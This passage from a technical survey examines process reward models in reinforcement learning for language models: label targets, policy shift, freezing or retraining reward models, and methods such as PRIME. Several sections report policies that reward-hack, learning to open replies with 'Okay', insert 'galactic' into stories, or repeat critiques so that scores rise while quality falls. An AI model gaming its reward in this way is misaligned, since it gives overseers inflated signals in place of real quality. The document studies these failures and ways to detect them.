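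Mixing labels from several policies can reverse even a plain ranking. In the opening example, suppose the regularised optimum completes the sound solution and the initial policy completes the flawed one. The sound solution then has a success rate of 0.71 and the flawed one 0.40, which is the reverse of the order that either policy alone would give.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing a step's success rate by the same model's success rate on the whole problem, and capping the result at 1. If the initial policy solves the problem half the time, the regularised optimum solves it 88% of the time. The mixed labels become 0.81 for the sound solution and 0.80 for the flawed one, which almost removes the reversal. Dividing the odds of success instead would remove it completely. The regularised optimum has exp(η) times the initial policy's odds from every partial solution,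 so the factor cancels and the labels are 0.33 and 0.67 whichever policy wrote the completions. Neither division is exact for unrelated models, because their odds don't differ by a constant factor.

Ding and colleagues applied their correction to data from three models. They started with 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and added 97,000 labelled by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting reward model did better than one trained on PRM800K, both at choosing among eight solutions and at finding errors. The larger dataset was also more varied, so the correction explains only part of the improvement.

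The only other way the choice can matter is through noise. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with eight values of η and ranked solutions by their weakest step, so η would have made no difference if the scores had been perfect. On GSM8K, best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 85.9% at η = 1 to 88.8% at η = 15, a difference of about 38 problems. On MATH, accuracy ranged from 37.4% to 41.0% with no clear trend. The GSM8K difference looks too large to be chance alone and may reflect how the training loss responds to noisy labels at different points on the scale.

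Another comparison by Qiao and colleagues fits the ranking argument well, though they ran it for a different purpose. They held back a fifth of their data to train the network that weighs the 20 heads. This fifth kept its original labels in the main experiment, but in an appendix they relabelled it with completions from the policy under test. The new labels made the scores much more accurate as probabilities, reducing the squared error from 0.173 to 0.123. They hardly changed which solutions the scores selected, and best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 56.7%.

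### Fixed and moving targets

Under reinforcement learning, a success rate changes as the policy changes. In the earlier example with η = 2, the mean of fresh completions rises from 0.25 to 0.71 as the policy approaches the regularised optimum, while a soft rule matched to the policy keeps the label at 0.477.

With the moving label, the team knows what to expect from the current policy, which it needs to set a sampling budget or judge whether a particular solution did better than usual. However, old labels become wrong as the policy changes. A fixed label avoids this, but it depends on η and on the assumption that training ends near the regularised optimum. If the policy stops improving at 40%, the fixed label of 0.477 is the success rate of a policy that training never produced.

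The two targets also differ in how well they separate partial solutions late in training. At η = 10, the regularised optimum succeeds more than 99.9% of the time from both half-finished solutions in the opening example, so no realistic number of completions would separate them. Their fixed values still differ, at 0.861 for the sound solution and 0.908 for the flawed one. Almost all of that difference is penalty, because the policy has to move further from π0 to succeed reliably from the sound solution. A team that penalises departure from π0 only to keep training stable may not want this difference in its reward, since it would reward the policy for preferring flawed working because π0 succeeded from it more often.

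### Stronger policies in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested a policy better than the one used to produce the labels, though they replaced the policy instead of training it. They trained a reward model on completions from a weaker model, then used it to choose among a stronger model's solutions. The table shows their results on MATH500 with soft-max labels, including two cases where the same model wrote both the solutions and the completions.

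| Solutions from | Completions from | One solution | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | The same model | 29.4 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | The same model | 42.8 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

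Labels from a weaker model still helped, adding 6 points for the stronger DeepSeek model and 4 for OpenMath2. But OpenMath2's accuracy stopped rising after eight solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 69.3% with soft labels and 16 solutions, then fell to 68.3% with 64. With hard labels, it fell from 69.7% to 68.8%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the gap between policies. A reward model trained on a weak model's attempts gives low scores to steps from which the weak model couldn't reach a correct answer, even though a stronger model could. This makes the second part of the error negative.

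Their other results suggest that the gap between policies is not the whole explanation. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on Mistral's completions and used it on Mistral's own solutions, accuracy with soft-max labels fell from 37.0% with 16 solutions to 36.3% with 64. There was no gap between policies, so the reward model's own errors must have caused the drop. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, accuracy kept improving, up to 41.9%.

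The outcome reward model's results are even more informative, because whether a finished solution has the right answer doesn't depend on who might continue it. Outdated success rates therefore can't explain the model's errors. Yet with the stronger DeepSeek model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 55.2% at 16 solutions to 53.4% at 64, and on GSM8K it ended at 88.1%, slightly below the 88.2% of a single solution. Unfamiliar text alone was apparently enough to make its scores less reliable.

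The soft-max labels did best with OpenMath2, where they beat hard labels by 1.6 points, or eight problems, at 64 solutions. The ranking argument applies here too, so a real advantage of that size would have to come from handling noise better.

None of these stronger models is the regularised optimum, π*, which writes the same completions as π0 with different frequencies. π* gives probability zero to any text that π0 would never write, and it keeps the relative frequencies of all correct completions unchanged. The paper's appendix gives GPT-4o as an example of the optimal policy whose completions call for the soft-min, but GPT-4o doesn't fit this description, even though it is much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

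A strong outside model meets neither condition, and applying the soft-min to its completions gives a number with no clear meaning. Suppose π0 succeeds 25% of the time from one step and 10% from another, while the outside model succeeds 95% of the time from both. At η = 2, the correct labels are 0.477 and 0.247. The soft-min of the outside model's completions is 0.861 for both steps, which is too high and hides the difference between them. Such a model can still serve as a judge of correctness, or as a prover if it isn't strong enough to succeed from every step.

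### Repairs and later mistakes

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, reject success rates as a target altogether. They argue that whether a step is correct is a property of the solution and shouldn't depend on the policy that continues it. In their view, completion-based labels are noisy because the policy can correct a wrong step and still reach the answer, which makes the step look right, or make a later mistake that makes a right step look wrong.

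Training changes how often both kinds of labeling mistake occur. Suppose a step gets the hard label 1 if at least one of eight completions reaches the correct answer. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the step is mistakenly labeled 1 with probability 34%. If training raises the recovery rate to 30%, that probability rises to 94%. But a right step that the policy rarely finishes correctly becomes less likely to be mistakenly labeled 0 as the policy improves.

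Ding and colleagues observed both patterns when they compared hard labels with the human-marked errors in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early were mostly on problems the completing model rarely solved. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, labels that placed it too late were mostly on problems the model usually solved, but for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they were spread more evenly.

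Xie and colleagues checked hard labels from seven Qwen models against the human labels in PRM800K. They then tried a correction in which a 7-billion-parameter judge model reads the successful completions. A completion counts as a failure for the step being labelled if a later step explicitly revises it. The table gives F1 scores for five of the seven models.

| Completing model | Hard labels | With repairs counted as failures |
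|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The smallest model gave the best uncorrected labels, and the largest gave some of the worst. In Math-Shepherd's 2023 experiments, labels from larger completing models had agreed better with people's judgments. Models that can repair their own mistakes may have changed this, though the Qwen models in the table also differ in their training. The correction reduced the gap between the best and worst of the seven models from 0.177 to 0.051, so the labels depended much less on the policy. It misses repairs that the completion doesn't mention, and it doesn't help with correct steps that look wrong.

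For those, the team trained a reward model on the corrected labels, used it to score its own training data, and replaced every label that differed from the model's score by more than a threshold. They then retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process. This works only if the model is right more often than the labels when the two disagree.

| Reward model trained on | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
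|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Labels corrected for repairs | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, with iterative relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

All three reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored solutions by the mean of their step scores. Moving the training target towards correctness nearly doubled the F1 score for finding errors. It also helped in choosing answers, but the best of the three only matched a majority vote, which reached 75.8%. The original labels may have been less noisy as success rates than these results suggest, because neither measurement tests how well they estimate success rates. For example, if the policy usually repairs a wrong step, a high label for that step is accurate as a success rate.

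The disagreement is therefore partly about what the policy is for. If only the answer matters, a policy that makes mistakes and corrects them is good. If someone will build on the intermediate steps, a wrong step should not get a high score, however the solution ends.

### An experiment to compare the targets

A test would need many partial solutions on which the targets differ, of the two kinds in the opening example: correct ones that the policy rarely finishes, and ones containing a mistake that it often corrects. The problems would need steps that a program can check. A small policy and short problems would make it practical to sample several hundred completions from each partial solution.

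The first stage would not use a learned reward model. The researchers would train five copies of one initial policy, each on a verifiable reward plus one kind of step score: the program's correctness check, the initial policy's success rate, the current policy's success rate (re-estimated from fresh completions at regular intervals), a prover's success rate, or the soft-max value. Because these scores are nearly exact, the reward model's part of the error would be close to zero. Every run would credit each step with only its own change in score, since summing the changes would cancel most of the differences between targets. They would also scale the step rewards to the same initial spread and give every run the same penalty for departing from π0.

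The second stage would repeat the runs with reward models trained on eight or sixteen completions per step. At each checkpoint, the researchers would sample completions from both the labelling policy and the current policy on the same partial solutions to measure the two parts of the error separately. They would also record the share of right answers, the share of those with flawed working, and the distance from π0.

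If the run with fresh success rates pulls ahead of the run with the initial policy's rates as training goes on, the gap between policies matters, and the soft-max run would show whether a fixed target can make up for it without new completions. If the five runs stay level in the first stage and separate only in the second, the targets differ mainly in how well a reward model can learn them. The correctness run might also end with sounder working but fewer right answers than the others. Each team would then have to decide whether sounder working is worth the measured loss in right answers.

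## Freezing, reweighting or retraining the reward model during policy training

If a step score estimates the current policy's success rate, developers have to update the reward model as the policy changes. A fixed target such as correctness solves only part of this problem, because the policy may still start producing text that the reward model scores inaccurately. Developers can freeze the reward model, reweight its old data, retrain it occasionally, update it at every iteration, or train the policy without one.

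### Keeping the reward model fixed

The option that takes the least work is to train the reward model once and restrain the policy instead, because this requires no new labels. Developers penalise the policy for moving away from its initial version, add verifiable rewards for problems with known answers (PURE used them on a tenth of its problems), and stop training when accuracy on held-out problems starts to fall.

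Freezing the reward model works for a limited time. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps against frozen reward models, one for counselling replies and one for short stories. In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising while quality on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic". These reward models score whole responses by human preference, not individual steps, but the runs show that the problem persists with 2026 policies.

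### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the old labels and change how much each one counts. Their reward model also scores whole responses. It learns from pairs in which a judge has marked the better response, and the method repeats the following loop:

1. PPO trains the policy on 100,000 samples, using the current reward model.
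2. For each old pair of responses a and b, the algorithm computes the weight π(a) × π(b) / (π0(a) × π0(b)), where π is the current policy and π0 is the policy that wrote the pair.
3. It retrains the reward model on the old pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
4. The current policy becomes the new reference for the penalty on departure, and the value function and the optimiser's state start afresh.

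A reward model of limited size can't match the judge everywhere, so its training data determine where it is most accurate. Reweighting the data makes the model more accurate on the kind of text the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with enough data and bounded weights, the reweighted model does as well on the current policy's text as any model of its kind could. Training without reweighting generally does worse, however much data it uses.

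In the main experiments, a larger reward model replaced the human judge. After three rounds of the loop, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.9% with ordinary PPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 89.6%, against 80.5% with PPO. On chatbot prompts, both models gained about three points.

The weights may not have produced these gains. Because the raw weights vary so much, the team raised them to the power 0.001. Suppose training has halved the probability of each of 100 tokens in a pair. The raw weight is 2^−100, which is practically zero, but the flattened weight is 2^−0.1, or 0.93. Retraining therefore uses almost the same data as before.

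An ablation suggests the same thing. In single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and PPO with the original reward model but a moving reference won 67.5%. The full method won 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so most of the two-round gain came from letting the policy move further. Weakening the penalty alone also helped PPO, but not as much as the full method did.

Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining every 100,000, possibly because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each restart.

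Reweighting would suit step labels that record correctness better than those that record success rates. The formula for the weights leaves out the judge's preference because the chance that the judge prefers a to b is the same whichever policy wrote them. A step's correctness doesn't depend on the policy either, but its success rate does. Reweighting partial solutions labelled with success rates would make the reward model better at predicting how often the *old* policy succeeds when it continues the new policy's text. To update the labels too, a team would have to reweight the completions used to estimate each one, and those weights can differ by a factor of 100,000.

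The method needs no new text or labels, but it requires the original policy's probability for every response in the data, which rules out most datasets that mix text from several models.

### Retraining on fresh samples

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) takes the more direct approach of retraining the reward model during policy training. In its iterative version of GRPO, the current policy generates new solutions, and the reward model continues training on them with 10% of historical data mixed in. The current policy then becomes the reference for the penalty, and policy training continues with the updated reward model.

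Moving the reference policy after each round lets the policy move further from the initial policy under the same penalty. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, two rounds at η = 2 take the policy as far as one round at η = 4. For example, if the initial policy succeeds from a given step 25% of the time, the first round at η = 2 raises the success rate to 71% and the second raises it to 95%.

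It also raises the correct soft-max label for the same step from 0.477 to 0.856 after the first round. Replaying the old label alongside new ones trains the reward model on two different scales.

Retraining a reward model on fresh data can correct the faults a team knows about and still leave others. Baldo and colleagues tested this in counselling. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Each new pair matched a good response from training with one that showed any of the bad behaviours they had identified. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new model still hacked it, mostly through different behaviours.

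The experiment shows that a reward model's test accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it will remain when a policy is trained against it. The reward model was retrained only once, before a new run, so the experiment doesn't show that continual retraining would fail.

Baldo and colleagues propose keeping the reward model fixed and correcting its scores during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looks for a recurring flaw that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a rule against it. A smaller judge model checks every response against all active rules, and each violation lowers the response's score by 0.5. A rule is dropped when none of the sampled responses breaks it.

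With these penalties, counselling quality peaked at 3.92 and was 3.80 at step 200, while story quality peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Both were well above the runs that used the reward model alone. The reward model's own score was lower in both tasks, as expected if the penalties removed undeserved points. A similar judge could check for the known failures of step scores, such as one-word steps and empty answers. But a habit has to appear in the policy's text before anyone can write a rule against it.

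### One iteration of PRIME

A reward model that learns from outcomes alone needs no step labels, so training can update it as often as the policy. PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, does this with the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues, which come from comparing two language models' probabilities. One iteration runs as follows:

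1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. The algorithm drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model π_φ and a fixed reference model π_ref both read the remaining solutions. Each token's reward is 0.05 × ln(π_φ/π_ref).
4. The algorithm adds up the token rewards of each solution and turns the total into a predicted probability that the answer is right, using the logistic function. It then adjusts π_φ to bring the predictions closer to the checked results.
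5. It subtracts the other three solutions' average token reward from each token reward and sums the results from each token on. To this it adds the solution's verifiable reward minus the average of the other three.
6. PPO updates the policy with these returns.

Suppose π_φ gives each token in a 400-token solution 1.02 times the probability that π_ref does. The total reward is 0.05 × 400 × ln 1.02, or about 0.40, which the logistic function converts to a 60% chance that the answer is right. In the main experiments, π_φ and π_ref both start as copies of the initial policy, so every token reward is zero at first and PRIME begins as ordinary training on outcomes.

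Updating the reward model lengthened each iteration by 28%, from 531 to 680 seconds. Estimating new success rates took much longer. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of partial solutions from sampled completions. Over 96 steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4% on MATH problems, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

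### Online and frozen versions compared

To test whether updating matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit reward model on 500,000 extra solutions by Llama and Qwen models. They froze this model in one run and kept updating it in another. In a third run, they started the reward model from the initial policy, as PRIME usually does, with no reward training beforehand.

Cui and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy by pairing right and wrong solutions from the policy and checking which one the model scored higher. The frozen model started with high accuracy that gradually fell, while both updated models became more accurate during training. The policy did worst with the frozen pre-trained model, better when that model was updated, and best with the updated model that had started as a copy of the policy. They suggest that this last model suffered less from distribution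 shift because it had learned only from the policy's own solutions.

The frozen run was a harsh test because Cui and colleagues set the penalty for departing from the initial policy to zero in all their experiments, removing the usual protection for a frozen reward model. The comparison shows that updating the reward model helps when the policy is trained without this penalty, but a frozen model might have done better with a well-chosen penalty.

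PRIME reached the same training reward as training on the verifiable reward alone in 40% of the steps and about half the time. At step 240, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the verifiable reward alone. The size of that gap depends on the checkpoint, since PRIME averaged 36.5% at step 160. With three other training algorithms, PRIME's advantage at step 240 was 1.7 to 3.6 points.

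### What PRIME's sum leaves of the step scores

PRIME combines token rewards by summing them, the rule that made training collapse in PURE's experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, repeats PURE's argument that adding up imperfect step scores also adds up their errors. PRIME avoids much of this accumulated error because each of its rewards is a change in a running total. When the changes from some token to the end are summed, the errors in between cancel, leaving the model's score for the whole solution minus its running total before that token.

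That running total acts only as a baseline. Leaving aside the average subtracted in step 5, PRIME therefore updates the policy in the same direction, on average, as it would with two rewards at the end of the solution, the verifiable one and a learned estimate of it. Giving the learned reward token by token can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change the objective. Cui and colleagues tried their reward model both as a source of token rewards and as a baseline, but neither version adds its score for the whole solution as a single reward at the end. A run that did so would show how much the division into tokens contributes.

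The reward model can still mislead the policy. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, but its finished solutions don't all have the same potential, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. A wrong solution that the model scores too highly receives too much reward until an update corrects the model.

Subtracting the average in step 5 makes the process return depend on length again. If the other solutions earn an average of 0.001 per token, a solution with a total reward of 0.6 has a process return at its first token of 0.3 if it is 300 tokens long, but −0.6 if it is 1,200 tokens long. PURE dropped a similar baseline after it taught the policy to write everything as one step. A policy can't merge tokens as it can merge steps, but it can still raise this return by writing fewer tokens.

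*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also objects that the reward model is trained only on whole solutions but then used to score unfinished ones. Many ways of dividing credit among the tokens give the same total, so the outcome labels can't identify the right one. The accuracy that Cui and colleagues tracked doesn't address this, because it is also measured by comparing whole solutions.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which act over several turns. Its reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. Learning from pairs avoids a limit of PRIME, whose loss needs a reward between 0 and 1. The paper says that PRIME works only with outcomes that are right or wrong, but Cui and colleagues trained with it on programming problems where the outcome was the share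 of tests passed.

Cui and colleagues also tried the current policy as the reference for PRIME and found training rewards close to those with the initial policy. In principle, the choice of reference determines whether the running total has a fixed or a moving target. If that total works mainly as a baseline, the choice would have little effect on the policy's update.

### Updating before scoring

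PRIME scores a batch of solutions before updating the reward model on them. Cui and colleagues also tried scoring the same solutions again after the update. This raised the reward model's accuracy but barely changed the policy's training rewards. Part of the accuracy gain may have been illusory, because the reward model had just been trained on whether those solutions were correct.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, update first and avoid that problem by scoring different samples. Their policy is itself a judge, which compares two responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. A right pick earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique is sound. For some of the data, people have written critiques, and another language model measures how well the policy's critique matches them. For the rest, a learned model called MetaRM predicts the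 reward. In each iteration:

1. The policy writes critiques for both parts of the data.
2. The algorithm scores the critiques that have a human counterpart.
3. It updates MetaRM on those scores.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the remaining critiques.
5. The algorithm updates the policy on all of them.

A frozen MetaRM started about as accurate as the updated one but lost accuracy as training progressed, while the updated one stayed accurate and produced a better policy. With human critiques for half of the data, the updated MetaRM did about as well as using human critiques for all of it. When scoring ran in parallel with text generation, the scheme added 26% to the time per step for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

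This comes closest to an online process reward with separate process labels, although the labels are for critiques rather than steps in mathematics. The human critiques stay useful throughout training because they describe the two responses, not the policy, so each new critique can be compared with them. A reference solution to a mathematics problem could serve the same purpose.

### Training without step scores

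Cui and colleagues list three obstacles to using process rewards in large-scale training. First, steps are hard to define, and even a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. Second, the reward model needs regular updates to prevent reward hacking, but new step labels are too expensive to collect during training. Third, building the reward model beforehand adds another expensive stage. According to Cui and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, did not use process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning because they had reached similar conclusions.

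*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a related argument to explain why its training also did without a value function. As solutions grow longer, the policy more often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial solution predicts the final result less reliably. The same argument applies to any step score that predicts future success. The paper adds that training may run for thousands of steps, which can move the policy far from its initial reference.

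PRIME overcomes the three practical obstacles by scoring tokens, learning from outcome labels and starting from the policy itself. It does not specifically address the argument about revision, because its running total still scores an unfinished solution. Cui and colleagues did apply it to a model that writes long solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After 330 steps, the model's average on five problem sets had risen from 48.9% to 52.0%. They report a similar training reward to DeepScaleR, an existing training recipe for the same model, in about a third of the steps. But they had to estimate DeepScaleR's curve from a published plot, and DeepScaleR's first stage ended slightly higher on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 (33.9% against 32.1% for PRIME).

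*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) cites Feng and colleagues, who report that language models develop some ability to judge reasoning steps through reinforcement learning itself. If so, a separate process reward model adds less as the policy improves, which strengthens the case for abandoning such models.

Practice has largely gone the same way. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues described answer checks and unit tests as the standard reward for mathematics and code, and saw learned reward models as valuable mainly for open-ended tasks that no program can check. Process rewards for mathematics therefore have to justify the extra resources they need compared with answer checks, which take little compute and are hard to hack.

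### Which old labels can stay

A team that updates its reward model usually has a stock of old labels. Whether it can reuse them depends on what they measure:

| Label | After the policy changes | After the penalty's reference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a step | Valid | Valid |
| Correctness of the final answer | Valid | Valid |
| Success rate of a fixed prover | Valid | Valid |
| Success rate of the current policy | Out of date | Unaffected |
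| Soft-max over the reference's completions | Valid | Out of date |

Hard labels go out of date, as success rates do, because both record what one policy could do. This problem hardly arises in PRIME, because it labels only finished solutions, as right or wrong, and recomputes the token rewards in every iteration.

Replaying success rates from several policies without adjustment can reverse the ranking of steps. Mixed rewards can also hurt the policy. When Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for sound critiques only on the half of the data with human critiques, the policy did worse than with no bonus. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

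The safest repair is to sample new completions from the old partial solutions with the current policy. Rescaling the old labels takes less compute. For this, the team relabels a small set of partial solutions with the current policy and measures how much the odds of success have changed. If the success rate on that set has risen from 25% to 71%, the odds have grown by a factor of about 7.3, and an old label of 10% becomes 45%. The factor may differ between easy and hard problems, so the team should check it separately on each.

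Storing the number of successes and failures as well as the final label also helps, because the team can then recompute a soft-max label for a different η without generating new completions. The record should also include the version of the policy that generated the completions, since the right formula depends on it.

### A loop for updating a process reward model

With a process reward model trained on completions, these pieces fit together as follows:

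1. The policy writes solutions, and a program checks the answers.
2. The team picks a small share of the partial solutions, favouring those where the reward model is unsure or disagrees with the outcome, and samples completions from them.
3. It turns each set of completions into a label. Here it chooses the rule over completions.
4. It adds a portion of old data, after recomputing or matching the labels that are out of date.
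5. It updates the reward model and tests it on new partial solutions that it has kept out of training.
6. The updated model scores the solutions that supplied no labels.
7. The algorithm combines the step scores into returns and adds the verifiable reward. Here the team chooses the rule over steps.
8. The policy trains on the returns, and the loop starts again.

The choice in step 3 depends on the target. If the target is the current policy's success rate, the label is the average outcome of fresh completions. If it is a regularised value, the formula used to compute the label has to match the policy that generated the completions.

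The rule in step 7 can stay the same from one round to the next if the scores keep their meaning, but a number inside the rule often has to change. For example, Clip penalises every step that scores below a threshold such as 0.7. If the scores are success rates and the policy improves until a typical step scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, most of the penalties vanish. The team then has to raise the threshold along with the scores, or reward changes in score instead. Switching from success rates to correctness labels would be a reason to reconsider the rule itself.

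Step 2 determines how much time this adds. With 1,024 solutions of ten steps and eight completions from each step, the policy would have to write 81,920 completions per iteration, with a total length about 36 times that of the solutions. At the speed of PRIME's experiments, generating them would add close to three hours to an iteration that otherwise takes about eleven minutes. Relabelling one partial solution in twenty would cut the added time to about eight and a half minutes, which still makes the iteration about three quarters longer.

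### Instability, forgetting and shared errors

Updating the reward model changes the policy's objective, so a solution that earned a high return in one round may earn a low one in the next. A value function trained on the old returns then becomes inaccurate. PRIME's main version avoids this second problem because it has no value function. When Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to base models without fine-tuning them first, accuracy rose very quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the policy's solutions had become too alike. Similar solutions also provide little new information for a reward model that learns only from them.

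After enough updates on fresh data, a reward model may also stop penalising mistakes that the policy no longer makes, because the data contain no examples of them. The policy can then start making them again. *DeepSeekMath* includes 10% old data in the training set, which gives some protection, but little in a long run. If the old data came evenly from ten earlier rounds, each round would supply only 1% of the training set. The lapsing rules of Baldo and colleagues have the same weakness, since the language model has to rediscover a habit that comes back.

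Updating the reward model does not correct mistakes in its training labels. In longer runs, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that their policy repeated the same critique many times, which raised the process reward while the share of correct picks fell. This happened because the language model that compared critiques with the human ones gave credit for repetition, not because MetaRM had fallen behind the policy. Each update could therefore only teach MetaRM the same error. The team fixed the problem by instructing the language model to check for repeated arguments first.

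*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists mutual adaptation between a policy and its evaluator as one of three general causes of reward hacking. As the two adapt, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. PRIME seems especially exposed, because its policy and reward model start as the same model and learn from the same solutions. Its answer checker protects against shared errors about final answers, but not about the steps leading to them. If the policy often reaches right answers through a flawed step, the reward model learns to reward that step, and every further update reinforces the error.

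A team can detect whether the policy and the reward model are drifting together only with labels that neither model has influenced. A few hundred steps checked by people or by a program would be enough, provided the steps come from the current policy's solutions and never enter the reward model's training data. If accuracy on final answers stays steady while accuracy on these steps falls, the two models are drifting together, and more frequent updates from the same labels won't correct it.
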